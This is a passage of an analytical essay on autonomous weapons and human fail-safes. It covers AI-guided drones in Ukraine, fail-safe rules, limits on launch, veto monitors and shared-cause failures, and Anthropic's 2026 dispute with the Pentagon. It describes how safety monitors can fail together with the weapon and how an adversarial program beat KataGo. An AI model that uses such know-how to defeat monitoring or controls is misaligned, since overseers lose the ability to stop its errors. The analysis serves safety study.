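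The next step was "last-mile targeting". The pilot selects a target on the screen and locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying at the target if the connection fails, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukrainian troops use such software for the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said that without the software his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates the software's large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing ones.

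In all these cases a person still chooses the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. However, the weapon can lose its lock on the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

Ukraine's Hornet drones seem to go further. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them on to Russian military targets "as they find them". His description leaves unclear whether a person confirms each target. If nobody does, the Hornet is fully autonomous in the same way as the Harpy.

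The best-documented Russian case is a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (International Business Times) reports that people sent the drone to the general area and that, according to investigators, it then selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found no communication antennas on the drones they recovered. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that the wreckage held an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software that investigators could still read.

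This is much stronger evidence than the UN panel had for the Kargu-2 in Libya, though it comes from one side in the war. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe calls the drone partly autonomous because people picked the area. Under the definition used here, it was fully autonomous because it had no antenna and so could not receive an order to stop. It may not have failed, since its operators may have wanted to hit a petrol station.

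It is hard to say how common such drones are. In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, said that both sides were in the early stages of combat testing software that picks a target and decides to attack, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. In October he said that Ukraine was detecting dozens of Russian Molniya drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that could work without constant contact, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Not all of these drones necessarily chose their own targets. McAuliffe writes that reliable numbers are unavailable, but that drones with AI guidance reportedly make up a small share of the millions both sides have used.

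Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will one day press a button in a smartphone app and the drone will do the rest, but the Kyiv Independent found that his company's main contribution so far had been to improve last-mile targeting. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure is the model's confidence score, not its accuracy measured in combat. A Ukrainian officer told the same outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. It also quoted a front-line pilot who called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech".

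### Three rules for a weapon that loses its link

Someone has to decide before launch what a weapon will do if it loses contact with its controller. Scharre groups the options into three rules, which we can apply to a drone with four missiles. The controller has approved an attack on a missile launcher parked at a farm, but jamming cuts the link ten minutes before the drone arrives. During those ten minutes, the drone's software classifies a second vehicle as a launcher, and a radar on a hill locks on to the drone as if to shoot it down.

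- Fail-safe: the drone attacks only the approved launcher. It leaves the second vehicle alone and may use jamming or other non-lethal measures against the radar, even if this means losing the drone.
- Fail-dangerous: it attacks the approved launcher and may use limited force in self-defence, so it can also fire at the radar.
- Fail-deadly: it attacks the launcher, the radar and the second vehicle, and has one missile left for whatever it finds next.

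If the second vehicle is really a milk tanker and the radar belongs to a friendly battery, the fail-safe drone makes no wrong attacks, the fail-dangerous drone makes one and the fail-deadly drone makes two. People can also mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one, much as an American pilot did in 2003 when bombing a Patriot radar.

Even the fail-safe rule lets one attack go ahead unsupervised. If a family takes shelter at the farm after the link fails, the drone will still strike the launcher beside them. A stricter rule would cancel every attack and bring the drone home when the link fails, but then a cheap jammer would protect any target. That problem led Ukraine to last-mile targeting.

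The enemy also chooses when to jam. Under the fail-deadly rule, a jammed drone keeps operating without its supervisor, so an enemy might hesitate to jam it near their own troops and be keen to jam it over the operator's troops. The enemy gains much less from jamming under the fail-safe rule.

Drones with last-mile targeting follow the fail-safe rule, because the pilot has already picked the target. The drones in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* are harder to classify. According to Ukraine, they used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. This was fail-safe if the pilots had already chosen particular aircraft, but closer to fail-deadly if the software picked among the aircraft on an airfield, although its choice was limited to a small area where almost everything was military.

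### Limits set before launch

A commander can restrict where a weapon searches, how long it searches, what it may attack and how much ammunition it carries. These limits work well against unforeseen failures because they apply even if no person or program has detected a problem.

Imagine a drone with ten missiles that searches 50 square kilometres an hour for eight hours. An undiscovered fault makes it mistake a common farm vehicle for a target, and there is one such vehicle for every ten square kilometres. In its 400 square kilometres the drone would come across about 40 of them, so it would fire all ten missiles at the wrong things. Tightening one limit at a time gives these results:

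| Limit | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| Ten missiles, eight hours | 10 |
| One hour of searching | 5 |
| An area of 20 square kilometres | 2 |
| Two missiles | 2 |
| Radars only | 0 |

The same limits also reduce the number of real targets the drone can hit, so commanders will be tempted to loosen them.

A geographic boundary works only if the weapon can determine its own position. Jammers often attack satellite navigation as well as the control link, so a drone may lose contact with its supervisor and the ability to locate itself at the same time. Ukraine's defence ministry says that some of its drones can then find their position by comparing landmarks such as roads and rivers with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian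 Jamming*, an engineer at the manufacturer KrattWorks says that its drone can return home or fly on through the jamming until it picks up the satellites again. For an armed drone that selects targets, flying on would be safe only if its weapons stayed disabled until it had determined its position. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

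A limit on duration stops a weapon that has strayed or stopped responding to commands, but only once the time is up. A limit on target type protects whatever falls outside that type. It doesn't protect a friendly radar from a weapon that targets radars, or people near a legitimate-looking target. If investigators are right about the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, the drone may have attacked the kind of object its makers had trained it to find.

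A small magazine caps the damage from one weapon but not from a fleet. Five hundred drones with two missiles each can still make 1,000 wrong attacks if they share a fault. Commanders could launch ten, look at the results, and only then launch more. They could correct the fleet between launches, as with HARM missiles, but only if they found out what the first ten hit.

### Safeguards that act during the mission

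Self-destruction enforces a time limit and gets rid of armed machines that no longer respond to commands. But the explosion may hurt people below, so making the weapon permanently unable to fire is often better, if the disabling mechanism is reliable.

Independent monitoring software can block attacks. Before each shot, it checks a short list of conditions, such as whether the target is inside the permitted area, close to a known friendly position, or answering a friend-or-foe signal. The C-RAM does part of this with automatic no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. A short program of fixed rules is much easier to verify than a neural network.

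A veto blocks any attack that breaks a rule on the list, whatever caused it. If the recogniser mistakes a school for a barracks, the monitor still blocks the shot as long as the school is on the no-strike map. It does not stop attacks that break no rule, such as one on the milk tanker near the farm. It also would not have protected the Tornado in 2003 if its rule had been to spare aircraft that answered the friend-or-foe query, because the Tornado did not answer.

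An automatic halt can stop a weapon when it detects a pattern that suggests a fault, such as too many targets. Suppose intelligence officers expect about three launchers in an area, and engineers program the drone to stop if it finds a seventh. A recogniser that mistakes every bus for a launcher will then make at most six wrong attacks. But if the true number of launchers varies at random around an average of three (a Poisson distribution), the drone will stop unnecessarily on about 3 per cent of missions because there really are seven or more. Stopping at the fifth would reduce the worst case to four wrong attacks but interrupt about 18 per cent of missions unnecessarily. Neither setting catches a fault that adds only one wrong target per mission or prevents the first wrong attack.

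The five-second trading pause in 2010 worked because people and their programs used it to return to the market. If a drone is out of contact, nobody can use a pause to intervene, so the drone has to hold fire until it gets home or someone restores the link. An enemy who learns what makes it hold fire can trigger that response with decoys.

### When the safeguard fails with the weapon

Automatic safeguards can share the weapon's weaknesses, just as a human supervisor can struggle with the same snowy scenes. If a drone uses one camera for both object recognition and terrain-matching navigation, fog, dazzling light or fresh snow can disrupt both. A second neural network trained on the same images may make the same mistakes as the first. Two separately written programs can both rely on a map that is a month out of date.

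Reliability engineers describe this with a number, β, for the share of failures whose cause also defeats the backup. Suppose that, as before, a recogniser proposes a wrong attack once in 1,000 cases, and the monitor misses a share m of the errors that have separate causes. The number of wrong attacks in a million cases is then

1,000 × [β + (1 − β) × m].

If m is 5 per cent, as for the alert supervisor, 50 wrong attacks get through when the weapon and monitor share no causes of failure, and 240 when a fifth of the causes are shared. Reducing m to 1 per cent lowers the 240 only to 208, while halving the shared causes lowers it to 145. Engineers may therefore prevent more wrong attacks by giving the monitor its own sensor than by making it more sophisticated.

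Having separate teams write the programs is not enough to ensure that they fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately for a simple missile-defence problem. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

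Mines are an example of better separation. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails in one in ten mines, the backup can fail in at most one in 100 of those. A battery that the fuse needs to work is a good candidate for the backup, because it runs down even if the timer fails. These figures are design requirements, not measurements of how real mines have performed.

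A human stop can also fail from the same cause as the weapon. Scharre points out that crews of today's automated defences are on the same ship or base as the weapon. Their controls are wired to it, and they can physically disable it without relying on software, for example by jamming the belt of a runaway gun. A remote supervisor has to go through software, so an enemy who hacks a weapon into attacking the wrong targets may also lock the supervisor out.

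### A person in a nearby vehicle

Scharre proposes moving human controllers closer to the weapons as an alternative to full autonomy. Jam-resistant radio links exist, but they have short range and carry little data, so the controllers would ride in crewed vehicles some distance behind the uncrewed ones and approve each target.

A slow data link is enough for a decision that can wait. At 10 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds to arrive, and a 5-kilobyte crop takes four. The controller could check a parked launcher this way but could not approve shots at incoming missiles in time. A poor photograph may also hide the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

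Unlike the technical safeguards, a nearby controller can recognise a problem that nobody listed in advance. The controller might see milk churns on the supposed launcher, or hear over another radio that friendly troops have reached the farm. If the controller noticed nothing, the drone's magazine size and time limit would still restrict the damage, so a military that can afford both has little reason to choose between them.

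Scharre had in mind expensive drones that fly with crewed aircraft, but drone use in Ukraine has developed differently. Nobody can safely park a control vehicle near a road 100 miles behind Russian lines, and an army that removed its operators partly to keep them alive will not want to send them forward. A relay aircraft might carry the link instead, but it would be another target. With hundreds of cheap drones, the controllers might also have too many photographs to check properly.

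Even if the link works only intermittently, a person could still approve each attack. A drone could cross the jammed zone with its weapons disabled, send a picture when contact returns, and attack only after a reply. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people in Ukraine still flew the drones manually until the final stretch, and that full autonomy, though perhaps technically possible, was hardly desirable militarily.

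### Can a bounded weapon do without a supervisor?

Phalanx and similar defences have had automatic modes for decades. They protect one ship or base against a narrow class of fast objects, and crews on the spot can switch them off. Their record is therefore evidence for limits combined with supervision, rather than for the argument by some defenders of autonomy that a tightly limited weapon needs nobody watching it. Hall thinks that even this record suggests a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, fratricide and unintended escalation.

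Mines are a better test because they operate alone. A mine is tightly limited by most of the measures above, since it stays in one place, attacks once and contains almost nothing that could behave unexpectedly. Yet old minefields keep killing civilians long after wars end, mostly because the mines have no time limit and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. So strict limits on area and ammunition do not make up for the lack of a time limit.

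Boundaries can also fail physically. States agreed at The Hague in 1907 that an anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. The mooring keeps the mine in its area, and the shutdown limits the harm if the mooring fails. An armed drone that can no longer determine its position is much like a drifting mine, and the same rule would suit it.

The case for using a weapon without a live supervisor is strongest when the weapon can attack only once, searches briefly, and operates where nothing else resembles its target. The commander can then accept the worst outcome possible within those limits, so no one is needed to prevent it. A torpedo fired into an area that the crew knows is empty of other ships nearly meets these conditions. Hundreds of drones hunting lorries on roads that civilians may also use fall far short of them, even if each drone carries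 a single warhead.

Limits also require people to make their judgement earlier. Whoever sets them has to know what will be inside the area for as long as the weapon is active, and that knowledge becomes less reliable over time. A commander could have limited the drone in Zaporizhzhia to one small warhead, ten minutes and a few hundred square metres around the petrol station, and it might still have killed the same three people. Someone watching through its camera would at least have had a chance to see them.

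## If weapons erred less often than soldiers, would a person still be needed?

People who control weapons also kill people they shouldn't, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though most of their data was correct. If machines made such errors less often than people, insisting on a human fail-safe could lead to more deaths.

### Arkin's argument for machines

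Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this objection in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He is convinced that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cites a US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Mistreatment was nearly twice as common among soldiers who were very angry or had seen heavy combat.

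Arkin thinks a machine would have several advantages:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until someone is clearly hostile.
- It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge.
- It need not disregard information that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress often do. The Vincennes is one of his examples.
- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
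- It could record crimes by the soldiers around it.

He also designed an "ethical governor", a program named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Before the weapon fires, the program checks the proposed attack against written rules drawn from the laws of war and the commander's orders. The weapon may fire only if the orders call for the attack and no rule forbids it.

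A check like this might have prevented one of the worst American errors in Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which its crew had mistaken for a different building, and killed 42 people. According to General John Campbell, the American commander, the crew sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates just before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. People were also slow to stop the attack. The charity reached an American officer about 12 minutes after the firing began, but the headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

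Kunduz is a good argument for letting a program veto a person's attack, but not for removing the person, because a military can let each veto the other's attacks. Arkin's governor, like any monitor that depends on the weapon's recogniser, could also approve an attack on a bus that the recogniser had labelled as a tank.

Some of the other advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons come from taking people out of danger, which remotely controlled weapons also do. A drone operator a thousand miles away has no need to shoot first to save his own life. To justify removing the operator, Arkin would have to show that operators cause more harm through anger, tiredness or misread screens than they prevent by catching errors. He accepts that nobody has shown this yet. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards, though he opposed a ban.

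### Which risks did the CNA report call low?

Lewis's 2018 report for CNA seems to support the same side, because it rates the real risk from the usual concerns about military AI as low. But the concerns he examined were mostly different: that AI will destroy the world, that lethal autonomy is already unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for it, and that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He wondered whether critics were like the BP managers who made employees put lids on their coffee cups while missing the dangers that led to the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster.

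The dangers he thought militaries were neglecting were close to those in the safety argument. They included black-box systems whose behaviour testers cannot fully predict, the lack of an operator to override a weapon when its information is wrong, and the loss of radio contact. He included the last because people who keep talking eventually correct many misunderstandings that would otherwise do harm in military operations. His report is therefore evidence against some popular fears, but not against the fear of unforeseen failure.

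Lewis also limited his reassurance to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform a specific task. That limit matters more now that armed forces use language models that can do many kinds of work.

### What self-driving cars show

When Scharre compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars in 2015, he had to imagine a 90 per cent fall in road deaths. There is now some evidence from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers studied the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The study was peer-reviewed, but the company was assessing its own product. If the figure is even roughly right, putting drivers back in charge of these cars would injure more people.

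Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so their rate takes longer to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. Carmakers can eventually log that many miles on the same streets where the cars will be used. An army cannot collect evidence about a war in this way before fighting it.

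Driverless cars have also had failures that a person would probably have avoided. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would almost certainly have known she was under the car. Every Cruise car had the same software, so the company recalled all 950.

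A power cut in the same city in December 2025 caused many Waymo cars to fail together. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. This caused only a traffic jam because a car can usually stop while it waits for an answer, which a ship's defences cannot do while a missile approaches.

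### Average harm and rare disasters

Even if autonomous weapons usually kill fewer people by mistake, a rare shared failure could outweigh the benefit. We can see how with an invented example. Suppose that supervised weapons cause 100 wrongful deaths in each campaign. Autonomous ones cause only 50, but in each campaign there is also a chance p that all of them fail together and kill 10,000 people. The average number of deaths with autonomous weapons is then

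50 + 10,000 × p.

This is more than 100 when p is above 0.5 per cent, or one campaign in 200.

| Chance of disaster per campaign (p) | Average deaths with autonomous weapons | Chance of ten campaigns without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 95% |
| 1% | 150 | 90% |
| 2% | 250 | 82% |
| 5% | 550 | 60% |

If p, the chance of a disaster in any one campaign, were 2 per cent, autonomous weapons would kill two and a half times as many people on average as supervised ones. Yet there would be an 82 per cent chance of fighting ten campaigns without a disaster, in which they killed only half as many people as supervised ones. Almost everyone who saw that record would conclude that the autonomous weapons were safer. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.5 per cent, a military would need about 600 campaigns without a disaster, and no country will ever fight that many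 with the same weapon. Engineers can estimate p from tests of the weapon's parts, but those estimates have the weaknesses of all such testing, including that it misses conditions nobody thought to try.

The example assumes that supervision prevents the disaster completely, which is generous. More generally, the break-even chance is

p = (lives autonomy saves in an ordinary campaign) ÷ (extra deaths in a disaster when nobody can intervene).

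If supervisors stopped the failure only after 1,000 deaths, the break-even chance would barely change, at 50 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.56 per cent. If they were so slow or trusting that 9,000 people died anyway, it would rise to 5 per cent. The case for keeping supervisors therefore depends heavily on whether they can stop the weapons in time. Limits on area and ammunition also weaken the case. If these limits capped the disaster at 1,000 deaths, the break-even chance would again be 5 per cent, and about 60 campaigns without a disaster would be enough to rule out a chance that high.

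Defenders of autonomy can fairly complain that an argument like this could block any technology, because anyone can imagine a worse disaster. If we replace 10,000 deaths with 10 million, the break-even chance falls to one in 200,000, which nobody could rule out. So whoever raises the possibility of a disaster should explain how it could happen and how large it could be. The number of weapons and their ammunition limit the direct harm. The harm from escalation is harder to put a limit on, because most of it comes from other people's reactions.

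A government might also reasonably keep a person in control to avoid a disaster, even if autonomous weapons would kill fewer people by mistake on average. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason, although most of them pay more than they get back. A country that lost 10,000 people in an afternoon to its own weapons could also lose the war or its allies, and the average number of deaths does not include those losses.

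### Who has to prove what?

Since tests may not settle the question, much depends on who has to prove their case. Lewis sets out two standards. Sparrow requires perfection, because we expect soldiers never to target civilians. Lewis rejects this because soldiers fell short of it in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. He prefers Simpson and Müller's standard, that the machine must pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He wants militaries to record how autonomous systems perform and compare them with systems in which people decide.

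Lewis also suggests that the burden could eventually shift. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. If a state could show that an autonomous weapon reduced the risk to civilians in some setting, he writes, one could argue that the state had a legal duty to use it instead of soldiers. He admits that the comparison would not be straightforward.

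Experience in Afghanistan shows why such comparisons need real data. Analysts found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties there, a surprising result for a weapon that can watch a target for hours. Commanders in the international force also reduced the harm their own soldiers did by making important decisions earlier, studying what normal life looked like in an area, and placing snipers so that troops would need fewer bombs. An autonomous weapon should therefore have to outperform well-prepared soldiers with good information, which is much harder than outperforming frightened soldiers at a badly planned checkpoint.

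It makes sense to put most of the burden of proof on those who want to remove the person, because they choose when to use the weapon, hold most of the test data, and expose civilians who have no say. But refusing autonomy can also kill people. Suppose that, in the example, waiting for human approval lets through enough missiles to kill another 150 people per campaign. Autonomy then saves 200 lives in an ordinary campaign, and the break-even chance rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. A country that loses a battle because its defences waited for approval may also be unable to protect its civilians. So when a saturation attack is too fast for anyone to check each target, those who want a person to approve every shot should have to explain how that person would help.

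### Do people and machines do better together?

Scharre wanted to avoid this choice by combining people and machines, and in 2016 he offered chess as evidence that such teams beat either alone. That evidence is weaker now. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself chess and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs in the world, without losing any of their 100 games. Chess programs have become much stronger since. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person with a good program can still choose openings and decide which lines to analyse, but can add little to the moves themselves.

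Go is a better example for Scharre's side. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. The same attack worked on other Go programs. A later study tested three defences, and newly trained attackers could get past all of them.

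KataGo therefore plays better than people on average and also makes a disastrous error that an ordinary player could see coming. Supporters of a fail-safe worry about this combination. But someone supervising KataGo would have to overrule a program that is right in almost every other disagreement, and most people would hesitate. The attack also came from a deliberate search, so it is better evidence of what an enemy could do than of how often such errors happen by chance.

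The broadest evidence on teams of humans and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two partners alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something.

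Whether people and AI did better together depended mostly on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The people overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, because people who were good at the task also knew when to trust the AI.

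Medical trials show a similar range. In a trial with 50 doctors, published in 2024, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses, against 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Combining people and AI worked better in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system scored each X-ray and sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the others to only one. This method found 29 per cent more cancers than having two radiologists read every X-ray without AI, and cut the reading work by 44 per cent. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so we don't know from it how much they added.

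Scharre's general claim is therefore wrong as it stands, because a team does not reliably beat the better partner. But most of these experiments count every error equally, whereas a fail-safe is meant to prevent the most serious ones. A supervisor who stops the only wrongful attack in 1,000 decisions, along with ten good ones, lowers the system's accuracy from 99.9 to 99 per cent. Most of these experiments would therefore count the supervisor as a burden, even if preventing the wrongful attack mattered far more than losing the ten good ones.

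The results suggest that when the machine is better at ordinary decisions, people should not keep adjusting them. They should instead have the power to stop the machine and should concentrate on cases where they have information it lacks. In the Swedish system, the AI flagged the cases that needed more attention. A weapon could do the same, but it would fail to flag the cases that matter most for this argument, where it is wrong and highly confident.

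### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the argument about reliability became a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. Otherwise, he threatened, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to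 make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's request in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making these systems more reliable. In *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Shah (2026) reported that a source close to the company called this a product safety judgement. The source said that AI behaves unpredictably in novel situations, which could lead to friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation.

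The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it only wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It did not argue that Claude was ready for such weapons. A buyer can want a contract without restrictions even if it has no plans to do what the restrictions would forbid. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, Thayer (2026) made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that limits on lawful uses leave the armed forces uncertain whether a system they depend on will be available.

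Parnell's assurance is also weaker than it sounds. "Human involvement" could mean that someone approves each target, or only that someone launches the weapon, as with the Harpy. Amodei's statement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far from ready he thinks the models are. His company lost business over it, which makes his claim more credible, though Anthropic also builds its reputation on safety. His claim covers frontier models, so it is little evidence about the simpler programs that guide a Phalanx or a Harpy.

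On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. He made the decision formal on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and got opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The order also records the government's concession that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.
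- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the law turns on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to block uses the military needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to cover deliberate subversion and not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

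On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

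Neither court decided whether frontier AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic had given unpredictability as a reason to keep people in control of weapons, but two of the judges in Washington treated it as a reason to let the government distrust the supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

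### An objection that better machines could answer

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would not remove that objection, and might even make the surveillance worse. His objection to autonomous weapons was about what AI can do "today". He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement that professional troops show, which sounds more like a moral objection. But he treated the missing safeguards as something people could build.

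Evidence that autonomous weapons are safer could answer one kind of objection but not the other. If independent testers somehow proved that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than a supervised one, even counting rare disasters, Arkin would want armies to use it, and Amodei's stated objection would largely disappear. Asaro would still object, because he thinks a person must judge each use of force however well the machine performs. So would those who think only a person can properly answer for a killing.

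Someone with a permanent moral objection has to accept that keeping a person in control may mean more deaths, and explain why that is worth it. Someone who objects only because the weapon is unreliable has to accept it once it is reliable enough, and should say in advance what evidence would be sufficient. Without that standard, a policy of "not yet" can become a permanent refusal that nobody has defended, or a supplier or government can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

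An objection based on reliability can also stop applying to one weapon while it still applies to another. A few hundred realistic trials might provide enough evidence for a torpedo that can attack only once, in an empty stretch of sea. Gathering enough evidence for thousands of armed drones that run the same software could take hundreds of campaigns.

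## What do states require, and would it secure a working fail-safe?

To address the risk of unforeseen failure, governments can require commanders to predict a weapon's effects, require tests to support the prediction, or limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. They can also require that a person be able to stop the weapon, and only this last rule secures a human fail-safe.

A drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If investigators are right that it had no antenna, nobody could have stopped it after launch. A rule that secured a fail-safe would have forbidden such a weapon, or at least made its users justify operating it without one.

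Existing law partly secures a working fail-safe. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But that duty begins only when somebody notices the problem, and a drone's operators can't do that if it sends nothing back. A lawyer could argue that keeping a radio link is one of the feasible precautions the article also requires, but the article doesn't mention radio links. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol.

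### Directive 3000.09

In January 2023, the Pentagon revised its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that someone must approve every attack. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. It added that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

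A commander who studies an area, sets a time limit and launches a drone to search for radars could therefore comply without seeing any of the targets. The directive regulates full autonomy but does not ban it. Its definition of autonomous weapons covers both those with a supervisor who can override them and those without one.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from saturation attacks are exempt from this extra review. The deputy defense secretary can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

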